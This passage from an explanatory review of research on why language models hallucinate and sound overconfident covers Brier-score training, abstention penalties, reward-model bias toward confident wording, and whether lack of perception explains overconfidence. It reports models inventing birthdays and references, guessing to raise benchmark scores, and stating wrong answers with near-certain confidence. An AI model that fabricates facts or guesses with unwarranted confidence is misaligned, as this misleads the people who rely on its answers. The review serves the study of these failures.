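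Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to express it. But the probe may have detected something simpler, such as how hard a question looks. Kadavath and colleagues had raised the same worry about models they had trained to predict which questions they could answer. They compared two equally capable models with different training data and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The effect is small, but general difficulty can't explain it. The distinction may not matter much for calibration, since a model that lowered its confidence whenever a question looked hard would already be less overconfident.

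The results may also not apply to the largest models. The correction requires a probe trained on questions with known answers, and this probe may work less well on unfamiliar subjects.

### Training a model to state its confidence

If ordinary rewards ignore confidence, developers can add a reward that depends on it. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a form of the Brier score, rewarding a model with 2c − c² for a right answer stated with confidence c and with −c² for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is 2pc − c², which is highest when c = p.

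| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Share of wrong answers stated with over 70% confidence | 88.6% | 3.9% |

Before the training, the model's Brier score was twice as bad as the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. After the training, the model still got nearly two thirds of its answers wrong, but its score was better than the 0.23 it would have got by stating 35.8% for every answer. It must therefore have learned to give its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones, as well as any lowering of its confidence overall.

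Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a warning marker whenever its reasoning became doubtful. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Under this scoring, using the marker raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. They used the marker, together with a probe, to decide when to search for more information. The share of wrong answers that triggered a search rose from 15% to 88%.

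A reward of this kind doesn't always teach a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three reasoning models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their replies. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries, so a model that almost never states 20% confidence has little chance to learn when 20% is right. When the researchers trained one of these models with a Brier-type reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. Its accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier mathematics test to a harder one, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

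Their remedy is to show the model a full range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 replies to each question and give each reply a target halfway between the overall success rate and that reply's own result. If 30 of the 50 replies are right, the target is 80% for the right ones and 30% for the wrong ones, so the average target is still 60%. The model then trains on equal numbers of replies for each target value. On 16 tests, this improved calibration and separation for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

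### How people respond to confident wording

Most answers don't include a confidence percentage, so readers have to judge the model's confidence from the wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), researchers asked three models to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm 100% sure" in their answers to 7,494 multiple-choice questions. They did this in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Online workers who reported an advanced command of the language rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and classifiers trained on their ratings scored the phrases from the two Llama models.

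Averaged over the languages, the most strongly worded answers were wrong 15% of the time for GPT-4o, 39% for Llama 3.1 70B and 49% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, but the Llama models' accuracy did not vary significantly with the strength of their wording.

Rathi and colleagues then recruited bilingual people, 45 for each of French, German and Japanese, and gave them hard geography questions in that language and in English, such as what the capital of Kiribati is. The participants saw only the beginning of a model's reply, like "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on about 65% of the strongly worded replies. People tend to rely even more on plain statements with no marker of certainty, and models usually answer this way when nobody asks them to express confidence.

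The models hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but this may not have made their answers safer, because participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. Participants relied on 79% of strongly worded answers in Japanese and 66% in English. Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by GPT-4o's error rates and estimated that 11.7% of strongly worded answers in Japanese would be both wrong and relied on, compared with 7.5% in English. These estimates are rough, because the error rates and reliance rates come from different sets of questions, and they assume that people are as likely to trust a wrong answer as a right one. GPT-4o and the Llama models date from 2024, so the error rates are probably too high for current systems, but the way people read hedges may have changed less.

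More hedging therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will be more careful, and some hedges give them no reason to be. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty from performed hesitancy. "Two summers of measurements suggest that the bay may be getting greener" limits the claim and gives the evidence for it. "The colour of the sea is a deeply complex question" sounds cautious, but readers can't tell from it which claim is in doubt or why.

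Bakhshi compared 150 argumentative texts by people, half of them experts, with 75 by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models. Performed hesitancy was twice as dense in the models' texts. However, the prompt told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human texts were published essays written without that instruction. The instruction may have caused some of the extra hesitancy.

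## Why training leads models to guess

In May 2025, OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues opened their preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, with this example. They define a hallucination as a plausible false statement, and their explanation doesn't involve perception. They argue that pretraining produces a model that makes up facts it had no way to learn, and that the usual way of scoring answers then gives developers little reason to stop it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, restated the argument and added an experiment.

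### Generating statements and judging them

Kalai and colleagues compare generating true statements with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the same sources as the training text, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. A base model can take this test without further training. We count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They proved that

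error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates a false statement, and the misclassification rate is how often it gets the test wrong. |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures a simple kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and how often such statements occur in the sources.

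The proof covers both ways of failing the test. If a false statement is above the cutoff, the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, but it makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the test error rate. If true statements fall below the cutoff, a calibrated model still gives all the statements below it the same total probability as they have in the sources. The true ones get only a small share, at most 1/|E| each, so most of that probability goes to false statements.

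Suppose writers always give a certain woman's birthday correctly, but none of those texts are in the training data. Ignoring leap years, there are 365 possible dates, and 364 of them are wrong. The model has no information about her, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364. It rejects every date, including the true one, and so gets half the test wrong. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

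A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a model would predict text that states birthdays very poorly, and its δ would be close to 1. The theorem applies to base models because pretraining tends to calibrate them, which keeps δ small.

This half of the argument explains false statements better than it explains overconfidence. In the example, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365 and is right one time in 365, so its probabilities are calibrated. But the sentence it produces, "She was born on 3 July", sounds certain, because people who write about birthdays usually know them.

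### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how often a model will be in this position, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences that give someone's birthday, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else. If we removed one of the 1,000 sentences at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text didn't give that person's birthday. The next such sentence from the same sources therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the training text.

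Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once is a way to estimate how many don't appear at all, so the result doesn't mean that the model forgets whatever it has read only once.

The 20% is a slight simplification. With a probability of at least 99%, the full bound for birthdays is

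error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts that appear once and N is the number of training examples. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound guarantees an error rate of about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about s, so with enough data the bound is close to the best possible.

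The theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nobody could work one out from the others. Birthdays are arbitrary, but grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur in millions of sentences, so a model can learn them and apply them to new sentences. Capital cities are also arbitrary, but each one appears many times in the training text. The share of capitals that appear only once is therefore zero, and the bound doesn't predict any errors.

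The bound also doesn't apply to "the sea is blue", because writers have repeated it so often. The colour of a particular bay on a particular afternoon, recorded in a single diary, is more like a birthday. By this account, whether the bound applies to a fact depends on how often the fact appears in text and whether it follows a pattern, not on whether people learned it by looking.

A model can still get repeated facts wrong for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

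Made-up references are harder for the theory to explain. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as reviews and their authors' web pages, yet models have often invented titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This may be true, but it makes the theory compatible with errors about common facts as well as rare ones. The theory's prediction about facts that appear once is more specific, and Kalai and colleagues report that a later study by Miao and Kearns largely supports it.

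The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors. Because real text has errors, Kalai and colleagues expect real base models to do worse than the bound.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models don't have to hallucinate, contrary to a common view. A program could answer some questions from a stored list, work out others with a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else, without ever stating a falsehood. Post-training could make a model more like this program, because post-training doesn't have to keep the model calibrated as a predictor of text. They argue that models still guess because of how people score them.

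Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore can't lower a model's score and might raise it. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, compared with zero for "I don't know".

Now suppose the rule is to answer only if you are more than 75% sure, and a wrong answer loses 3 points. "I don't know" still scores zero. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.75.

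| Probability of being right | Expected score under plain accuracy | Expected score with 3 points off for an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A model that is 60% sure should therefore guess under plain accuracy but abstain under the second rule. For any threshold t, the matching penalty is t/(1 − t), which gives 1 point for 50% and 9 points for 90%. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* article.)

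Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains hallucinations.

They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of them. o4-mini was more accurate, but with one point for each right answer and one point off for each error, it would score −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05. When told to always guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first comparison wasn't because it knew less.

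Kalai and colleagues claim that tests lead to hallucinations indirectly, because developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by test scores, and so end up with models that guess. This argument about incentives is plausible, but they haven't shown that developers would build models that guess less if the main leaderboards changed their rules.

### Stating the penalty in the question

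If test designers penalised errors without stating the penalty, a model would have no basis for deciding how confident it should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, as some human exams do, and making this change to established tests instead of adding new hallucination tests. A good model would then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain more often as the penalty rises.

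The experiment in *Nature* tested whether such a rule would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice and replies "I don't know" if it judges that its two answers disagree. The researchers tried this with four leading models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each cell in the table gives the score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Plain accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a stated rule equivalent to 1 point off for errors |
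|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to rank high on an ordinary leaderboard would leave it out. But when the question stated the penalty for errors, the safeguard improved every model's score. An unstated penalty would also have favoured the safeguard, though stating the penalty helped the models even without the safeguard. Under the same penalty, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question didn't mention it and 0.18 when it did.

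But the models didn't follow the rule well. They nearly always abstained more as the threshold rose, yet without the safeguard, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

Smaller models may hardly respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, the threshold had little effect on whether they gave it. A high abstention rate can therefore result from the prompt's wording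 rather than the stakes.

Wording also mattered for a larger model in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). With the prompt the researchers used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them the model abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. The paraphrase they chose let the model ask an "oracle" for help instead of just declining to answer.

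*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with prompts that set penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. With a 100-point penalty, answering gives a better expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 99% sure. According to Moon, such penalties only partly changed how often the models abstained.

These tests used models that developers hadn't specifically trained to follow such rules. An earlier attempt to train one had failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traced the failure to how the training method scales rewards. The method compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation, which removes the penalty's size from the training signal. If three answers are right and one is wrong, the wrong one gets −1.73 and the right ones get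 0.58 each, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9.

He and colleagues left out the division and scaled the rewards so that the largest penalties wouldn't dominate. As the target accuracy in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. A single model can therefore learn to adjust to the stated target, although this one still answered too often at the 90% target.

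Most users never say how confident a model should be before it answers, a limitation that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that abstains at the right times in a test with a stated penalty for wrong answers might still guess in an ordinary conversation.

### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Post-training can also encourage confidence more directly. If the reward model, the network that predicts how people would judge answers, gives confident answers higher scores even when they are wrong, the assistant will learn to sound confident.

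In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether people had preferred or rejected the answer. Assistants also stated higher confidence after training on human preferences than before it.

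Newer reward models have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one at the top of a leading ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some of the answers. A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher with this hedge than without it, but all five scored it lower. When the researchers hedged only the right answer, the models' accuracy in scoring it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

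The raters may be the source of this bias. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. Human raters showed a similar dislike of doubt but no preference for expressions of certainty. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to leave out "I think" more than to add "I'm certain".

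Developers can correct some of this by changing the reward model. Leng and colleagues trained one to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained with it had a calibration error on school mathematics 6.44 percentage points lower than one trained with the ordinary reward model, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Fein and colleagues removed the direction for hedging from reward models' internal activity. The models then tended to prefer direct answers when they could identify the right answer and hedged answers when they couldn't.

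This bias is separate from the one Kalai and colleagues describe. Scoring by accuracy alone rewards a model for answering when it should abstain, whereas these reward models give higher scores to a confident tone even when the answer is the same. New scoring rules on leaderboards wouldn't remove the bias towards a confident tone unless developers also changed their reward models.

### Models that can search

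The bound on birthday errors applies to a base model that answers from what it learned in pretraining. An assistant with a search engine can find an obituary that was missing from its training data, so the bound is little help in predicting how often it will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues agree that search reduces hallucinations, but their argument about scoring doesn't depend on where the model gets its information. Some birthdays aren't online, and when a search finds nothing, scoring by accuracy alone still rewards a guess.

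### Do the models of 2026 guess less?

Some models guess much less than others. Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that subtracts a point for a wrong answer but not for declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in late 2025, its rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In a later Artificial Analysis ranking, in which GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, the lowest rate was 17%. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, two Gemini 4 models have a rate of 4%.

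The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, but this probably explains little of the fall, since the rate counts only questions that a model didn't get right. Google's newer models evidently decline to answer far more often when they don't know. It is less clear whether changed scoring is the reason, because the ranking doesn't show what Google changed in training.

The most accurate model on the test, Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67. It must therefore get about 12% wrong, which gives it a hallucination rate of about 57%. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is overconfident, although The Decoder treats it as a sign of that. Of Claude Fable 5.2's answers that are either right or wrong, about 87% are right. If it were 87% sure of each of those answers, it would be perfectly calibrated and still have the same hallucination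 rate. It would also be right to answer, because under this test's rule a guess raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure.

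## Whether the lack of perception explains the overconfidence

Scoring rules and reward models can make a language model overconfident whether or not it perceives anything. Several recent writers blame overconfidence on models' lack of contact with the world. Both explanations could be partly right, so evidence for one doesn't refute the other.

### The argument

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) divides human judgment into seven stages and argues that language models differ from people at every one, calling these differences "fault lines". At the "grounding" fault line, people start from what they see, hear and learn from others, while models start from text. At the "metacognitive" fault line, people notice when they are unsure and can withhold judgment, but the paper states that "LLMs lack metacognition entirely"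 (metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking). On this view, hallucination is unavoidable because a model must always produce some output.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the resulting condition Epistemia. Plausibility replaces any evaluation of whether a statement is true, and the user feels that she knows something although nobody has judged it.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that a model has no unmediated access to the world and instead relies on text that people have already grounded. They treat hallucinations as intrinsic to this design, not as bugs. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, add that when a model states how sure it is, the statement is just more generated text. In their view, the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often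 they are right when they do. (The paper lists Duo Dimensio, a company with an interest in the alternative it recommends, among its affiliations.)

Together, the three papers suggest an argument in four steps:

1. A language model has no access to the world.
2. It therefore can't tell a true statement from a plausible one.
3. So nothing inside it tracks when it is wrong.
4. So it sounds just as sure when it is wrong as when it is right.

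### Access to the world

If "access" means direct contact, a model trained only on text has no access to the world. A model that takes images is harder to classify. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call its access "derivative", because it receives processed images and doesn't explore the world with a body.

In the diagrams of Floridi and his co-authors, an arrow labelled "experience" connects people directly to the world, and models have no such arrow. But this arrow plays no part in their definition of hallucination. For a person in situation h, P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reading reliable content. P_AI(h) is the set of claims that she would take from the model's output. The model hallucinates when

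P_AI(h) ⊄ P_human(h)

that is, when its output contains a claim that the ideal reader wouldn't have drawn. "The Baltic is saltier than the Atlantic" would be such a claim. The ideal reader doesn't have to taste the Baltic to reject it, because she can find the answer in a book. So on this definition, a hallucinating model has failed to match a good reader, and she didn't use perception either.

The definition also doesn't account for degrees of confidence. A claim either belongs to the set or doesn't, so a false claim counts the same whether it is stated hesitantly or with certainty. The definition may help explain why a model makes false statements, but it can't explain why the model is overconfident in them.

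### True statements and plausible ones

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe text generation as a random walk from one token to the next. In their view, the model draws true and false continuations from the same probabilities and has nothing inside it that separates the two.

Although the pretraining loss contains no term for truth, true statements can still be more probable than false ones, because people who are right about something tend to agree, while people who are wrong often make different mistakes. If 90 of 100 travellers write that the Baltic is less salty than the ocean and the other ten each make a different error, a model that predicts their writing will assign the highest probability to the true statement. This doesn't work when most writers make the same mistake, as in the Sydney example.

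People also learn most of what they know about history, medicine or distant seas from descriptions, which they check by comparing sources and looking for contradictions. A model may do this less well than a careful reader, but a lack of direct contact with the subject doesn't make it impossible.

### Signals of error

Psychologists treat metacognition as a matter of degree. They measure both calibration and sensitivity, as van Duijn and colleagues explain. Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and psychologists often express it relative to how well the person does the task itself. Researchers now apply these measures to language models.

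By such measures, "entirely" is too strong. Probes have predicted from a model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly, before it wrote a word. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found another signal of correctness in older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, on 2,487 questions from a US medical exam. The models stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong, but the probability they gave to the chosen option was significantly more likely to exceed 80% when that option was right. When it was wrong, they often spread the probability over several options.

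Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that this isn't self-monitoring. A sailor who sees a compass needle wobble near a magnet knows not to trust the reading, but the compass isn't monitoring anything. They may be right about metacognition in the full human sense. However, the third step of the argument requires that nothing inside the model tracks its errors, and an internal signal that correlates with errors is enough to refute that.

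Vandeventer and colleagues' claim about stated confidence has more support. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), a vision-language model described a picture, reasoned about it, and then rated its confidence in its seeing and its reasoning from 0 to 10. When the researchers varied parts of what the model had written, the probabilities of the different ratings for seeing hardly changed in about 64% to 73% of cases. In a version trained for better calibration, the figure was 70% to 79%. The ratings seem to depend little on the text they are supposed to assess.

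But generated text can carry information. A digital thermometer displays only digits, which are useful because the temperature determines which ones appear. Training with a Brier-type reward has tied stated confidence much more closely to accuracy without giving the model any new senses. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that developers can impose calibration from outside, but object that a language model doesn't have it by nature.

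### How sure models sound when they are wrong

*Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of the Chinese nursing exam, nearly confirms the last step for older models. Four systems answered 237 questions and rated their confidence. They gave high ratings to between 97% and 99.5% of their right answers and to between 88% and 94% of their wrong ones, so a nurse who relied on the ratings would have caught few of the mistakes.

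*Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, reports more favourable results. Models were right more than 90% of the time when they reported high confidence, and their accuracy fell steadily as their reported uncertainty rose.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. On the nursing exam, Gemini 2.0 Pro was highly confident in 94% of its wrong answers, but about 87% of its highly confident answers were right because it made few mistakes. The Brazilian result goes further because answers with lower confidence ratings were in fact less reliable. Both exams were written, so differences in what the models could perceive probably don't explain the different results.

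A convincing explanation is an even poorer guide to accuracy than a rating. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) asked language models to improve how a compiler optimises programs and to tune the settings of a training run. In the compiler task, the models could observe little of what caused the results, and their changes worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. In the tuning task, they could observe much more, and their explanations were correct 30 points more often than their changes worked. He doesn't claim that observability caused the reversal, since the tasks differ in other ways. But the explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so their coherence didn't show whether they were correct.

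Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that epistemia persists even when a model's outputs are accurate and calibrated, because the user still receives a conclusion without the process of reaching it. They may be right, but a condition that a perfectly calibrated model would also produce can't explain why actual models are badly calibrated.

### Three routes from missing perception to false confidence

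The four-step argument fails as a proof, but a lack of perception could still contribute to overconfidence. It could do so because the model lacks information, because it can't check its statements, or because it copies the confident tone of people who saw what they were writing about.

Vandeventer and colleagues give a mathematical account of missing information. Suppose a question has m possible answers, and η is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, that remains after reading a description. Then for any model that relies on the description,

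error rate ≥ (η − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

For example, a model might have to estimate the height of the waves when the only description in a ship's log is "heavy swell". If there are 17 possible heights, and the description rules out one and leaves the other 16 equally likely, η is 4 bits and the error rate must be at least 3/4. (The best guess would be wrong 15 times out of 16.) More computing power cannot lower this limit.

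A reader with good eyesight can't lower it either if they have only the log. Vandeventer and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which people tried to match written descriptions to wines. On the interpretation they cite, even experienced tasters often did little better than chance. They could taste the wines, but the descriptions had left out what they needed.

Missing information therefore predicts errors where the text has too little detail, but it doesn't predict overconfidence, since a model that gives each of the 16 heights a probability of 1/16 is perfectly calibrated.

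A model that can't check its statements will keep mistakes that a single look would correct. It will be overconfident only if it doesn't allow for such mistakes. The sailor in the windowless room allows for them when she says "probably grey". People may learn how much to allow for error by finding out how often they were wrong. A model can get similar feedback in training without a camera, from text or from answers that developers have marked.

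The third route leads most directly to overconfidence. A sailor who writes "the water was green that morning" doesn't hedge, because she saw it. A model trained on many such sentences can write one in the same tone without her evidence. GPT-4 did something like this when it justified a guess about instruction manuals by saying "Most I've seen". If this route explains the overconfidence, a model's confidence should be least justified on matters that writers usually know but the model can't work out, such as the colour of one bay on one morning.

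But a writer can be sure of things she hasn't perceived. People who state a birthday have usually read it or heard it from someone, and models make up birthdays in the same assured tone. The model lacks the writer's evidence, whether or not that evidence is perceptual.

| Route | Effect on errors | Effect on confidence | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | More errors where text says too little | None by itself | Any source that contains the information |
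| No checking | Mistakes go uncorrected | Too high if the model doesn't allow for it | Search, instruments or feedback in training |
| Copied assurance | None by itself | Assured wording where writers usually knew | Training the wording to fit the model's own evidence |

### Guessing what a drawing shows

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots on five tasks. In one, 164 people and two models tried to identify 20 quick sketches. People got an average of 12.4 right, ChatGPT, running GPT-4, got 12.5, and Gemini 1.5 Flash got 0.93. Gemini had predicted before the task that it would get about 10 right, and afterwards it estimated that it had got 14.4.

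The model saw the pictures badly and didn't adjust for it. The other tasks help to show whether the pictures caused the overconfidence. They covered popular culture, life at an unnamed university, American football results and Oscar winners. The table shows the percentage of answers each group thought after finishing that it had got right, minus the percentage it actually got right. The differences are in percentage points, calculated from the averages in the paper, and a positive number means overconfidence.

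| Task | People | ChatGPT | Gemini or Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | +2 | +18 | +67 |
| Popular culture | −8 | +15 | +30 |
| University life | +4 | +22 | +12 |
| Football results | −2 | +1 | +9 |
| Oscar winners | +7 | +7 | 0 |

ChatGPT overestimated its score about as much on written questions as on sketches. Gemini overestimated its score by far more on sketches, but it also got almost all of them wrong, and a model that always predicts a score of about 70% will look most overconfident where it scores lowest. The companies updated the models between studies, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. One of the two Claude models that took the popular-culture quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, underestimated its score by 5 points.

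ChatGPT's overconfidence also resembled that of people who could see. The two had a correlation of 0.91 across the words that the sketches stood for, probably because some sketches looked like something else.

People and the models differed most clearly after the sketches. People's estimates moved closer to their real scores, while both models' estimates moved further away. Nobody had received feedback during the main round, and Cash and colleagues suggest that people use feelings such as how easily an answer came to mind. If so, the experience the models lacked here was of their own thinking, not of the outside world. On popular culture, however, both Claude models became better calibrated after the task, and people didn't.

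### The colour of a kiosk in Madrid

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 50 questions they called "unknowable", because answering them would require access to specific objects or events. One question, about the colour of a kiosk on a street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026, shows the models' lack of perception especially clearly. Each question had four options, and the models had to choose one and give the probability that it was right.

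On these questions, models typically stated 25% confidence, the correct figure for a random guess among four options. The better models were underconfident, because they guessed right more often than that. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by far the worst calibrated of the 15, was slightly underconfident. If a lack of perception made models overconfident, these questions should have produced the worst overconfidence. Flash-Lite was instead severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and about the exact wording of well-known books (such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*), which can be known from text alone.

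The format made caution easier because the scale gave 25 as the value for a random guess. The researchers also recorded refusals as 25%, though most refusals concerned the wording of books. In an ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for a probability, a model might simply name a colour, as models did when a prompt implied that they had received a picture. But the kiosk result shows that a model can state an appropriate level of confidence about something it cannot perceive.

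### Replacing a photograph with a description

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide the best experimental evidence for a link between the lack of perception and overconfidence, in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*. They asked LLaVA-1.5, an older vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, 4,500 questions about photographs. They then replaced each photograph with a detailed description, and finally with a picture that an image generator made from that description.

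| What the model received | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 88% | 0.09 |
| Written description | 72% | 0.25 |
| Picture generated from the description | 84% | 0.15 |

Without the photograph, the model was less accurate and much more overconfident, as the argument from missing perception predicts. But the generated picture removed more than half of the increase in calibration error, even though the image generator had never received the photograph. It could add typical details, such as what a kitchen usually looks like, but no evidence about the kitchen in the photograph. Kim and colleagues conclude that missing information can't fully explain the overconfidence. The model had learned to answer such questions with an image in its input, and it worked badly without one.

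Learning from images also didn't improve calibration in general. On written exam questions, LLaVA had a calibration error of 0.42, compared with 0.20 for Vicuna, the text-only model its developers built it on. LLaVA was also less accurate, at 40% compared with 54%.

Kim and colleagues then added a small module that turns the text of a question into stand-in visual features. LLaVA became much better calibrated on the written questions without seeing anything new. Its calibration error fell to 0.04, and its accuracy rose to 62%. They attribute this to "imagined" vision, but they had trained the module on 2,000 questions of the same kind with the right answers, so some of the gain may have come from that training.

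Other vision-language models are overconfident when looking at real pictures. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about images with an average confidence of 99.9%, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. According to the paper, the 99.9% may partly reflect how the researchers calculated confidence for very short answers. *VL-Calibration* (2026) examined 1,000 answers and found that the main source of overconfident mistakes was visual hallucination, in which a model misperceives details or reports some that aren't there. Poor vision can therefore lead to overconfidence, but only if the model treats what it sees as more reliable than it is.

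### Walking to the car wash

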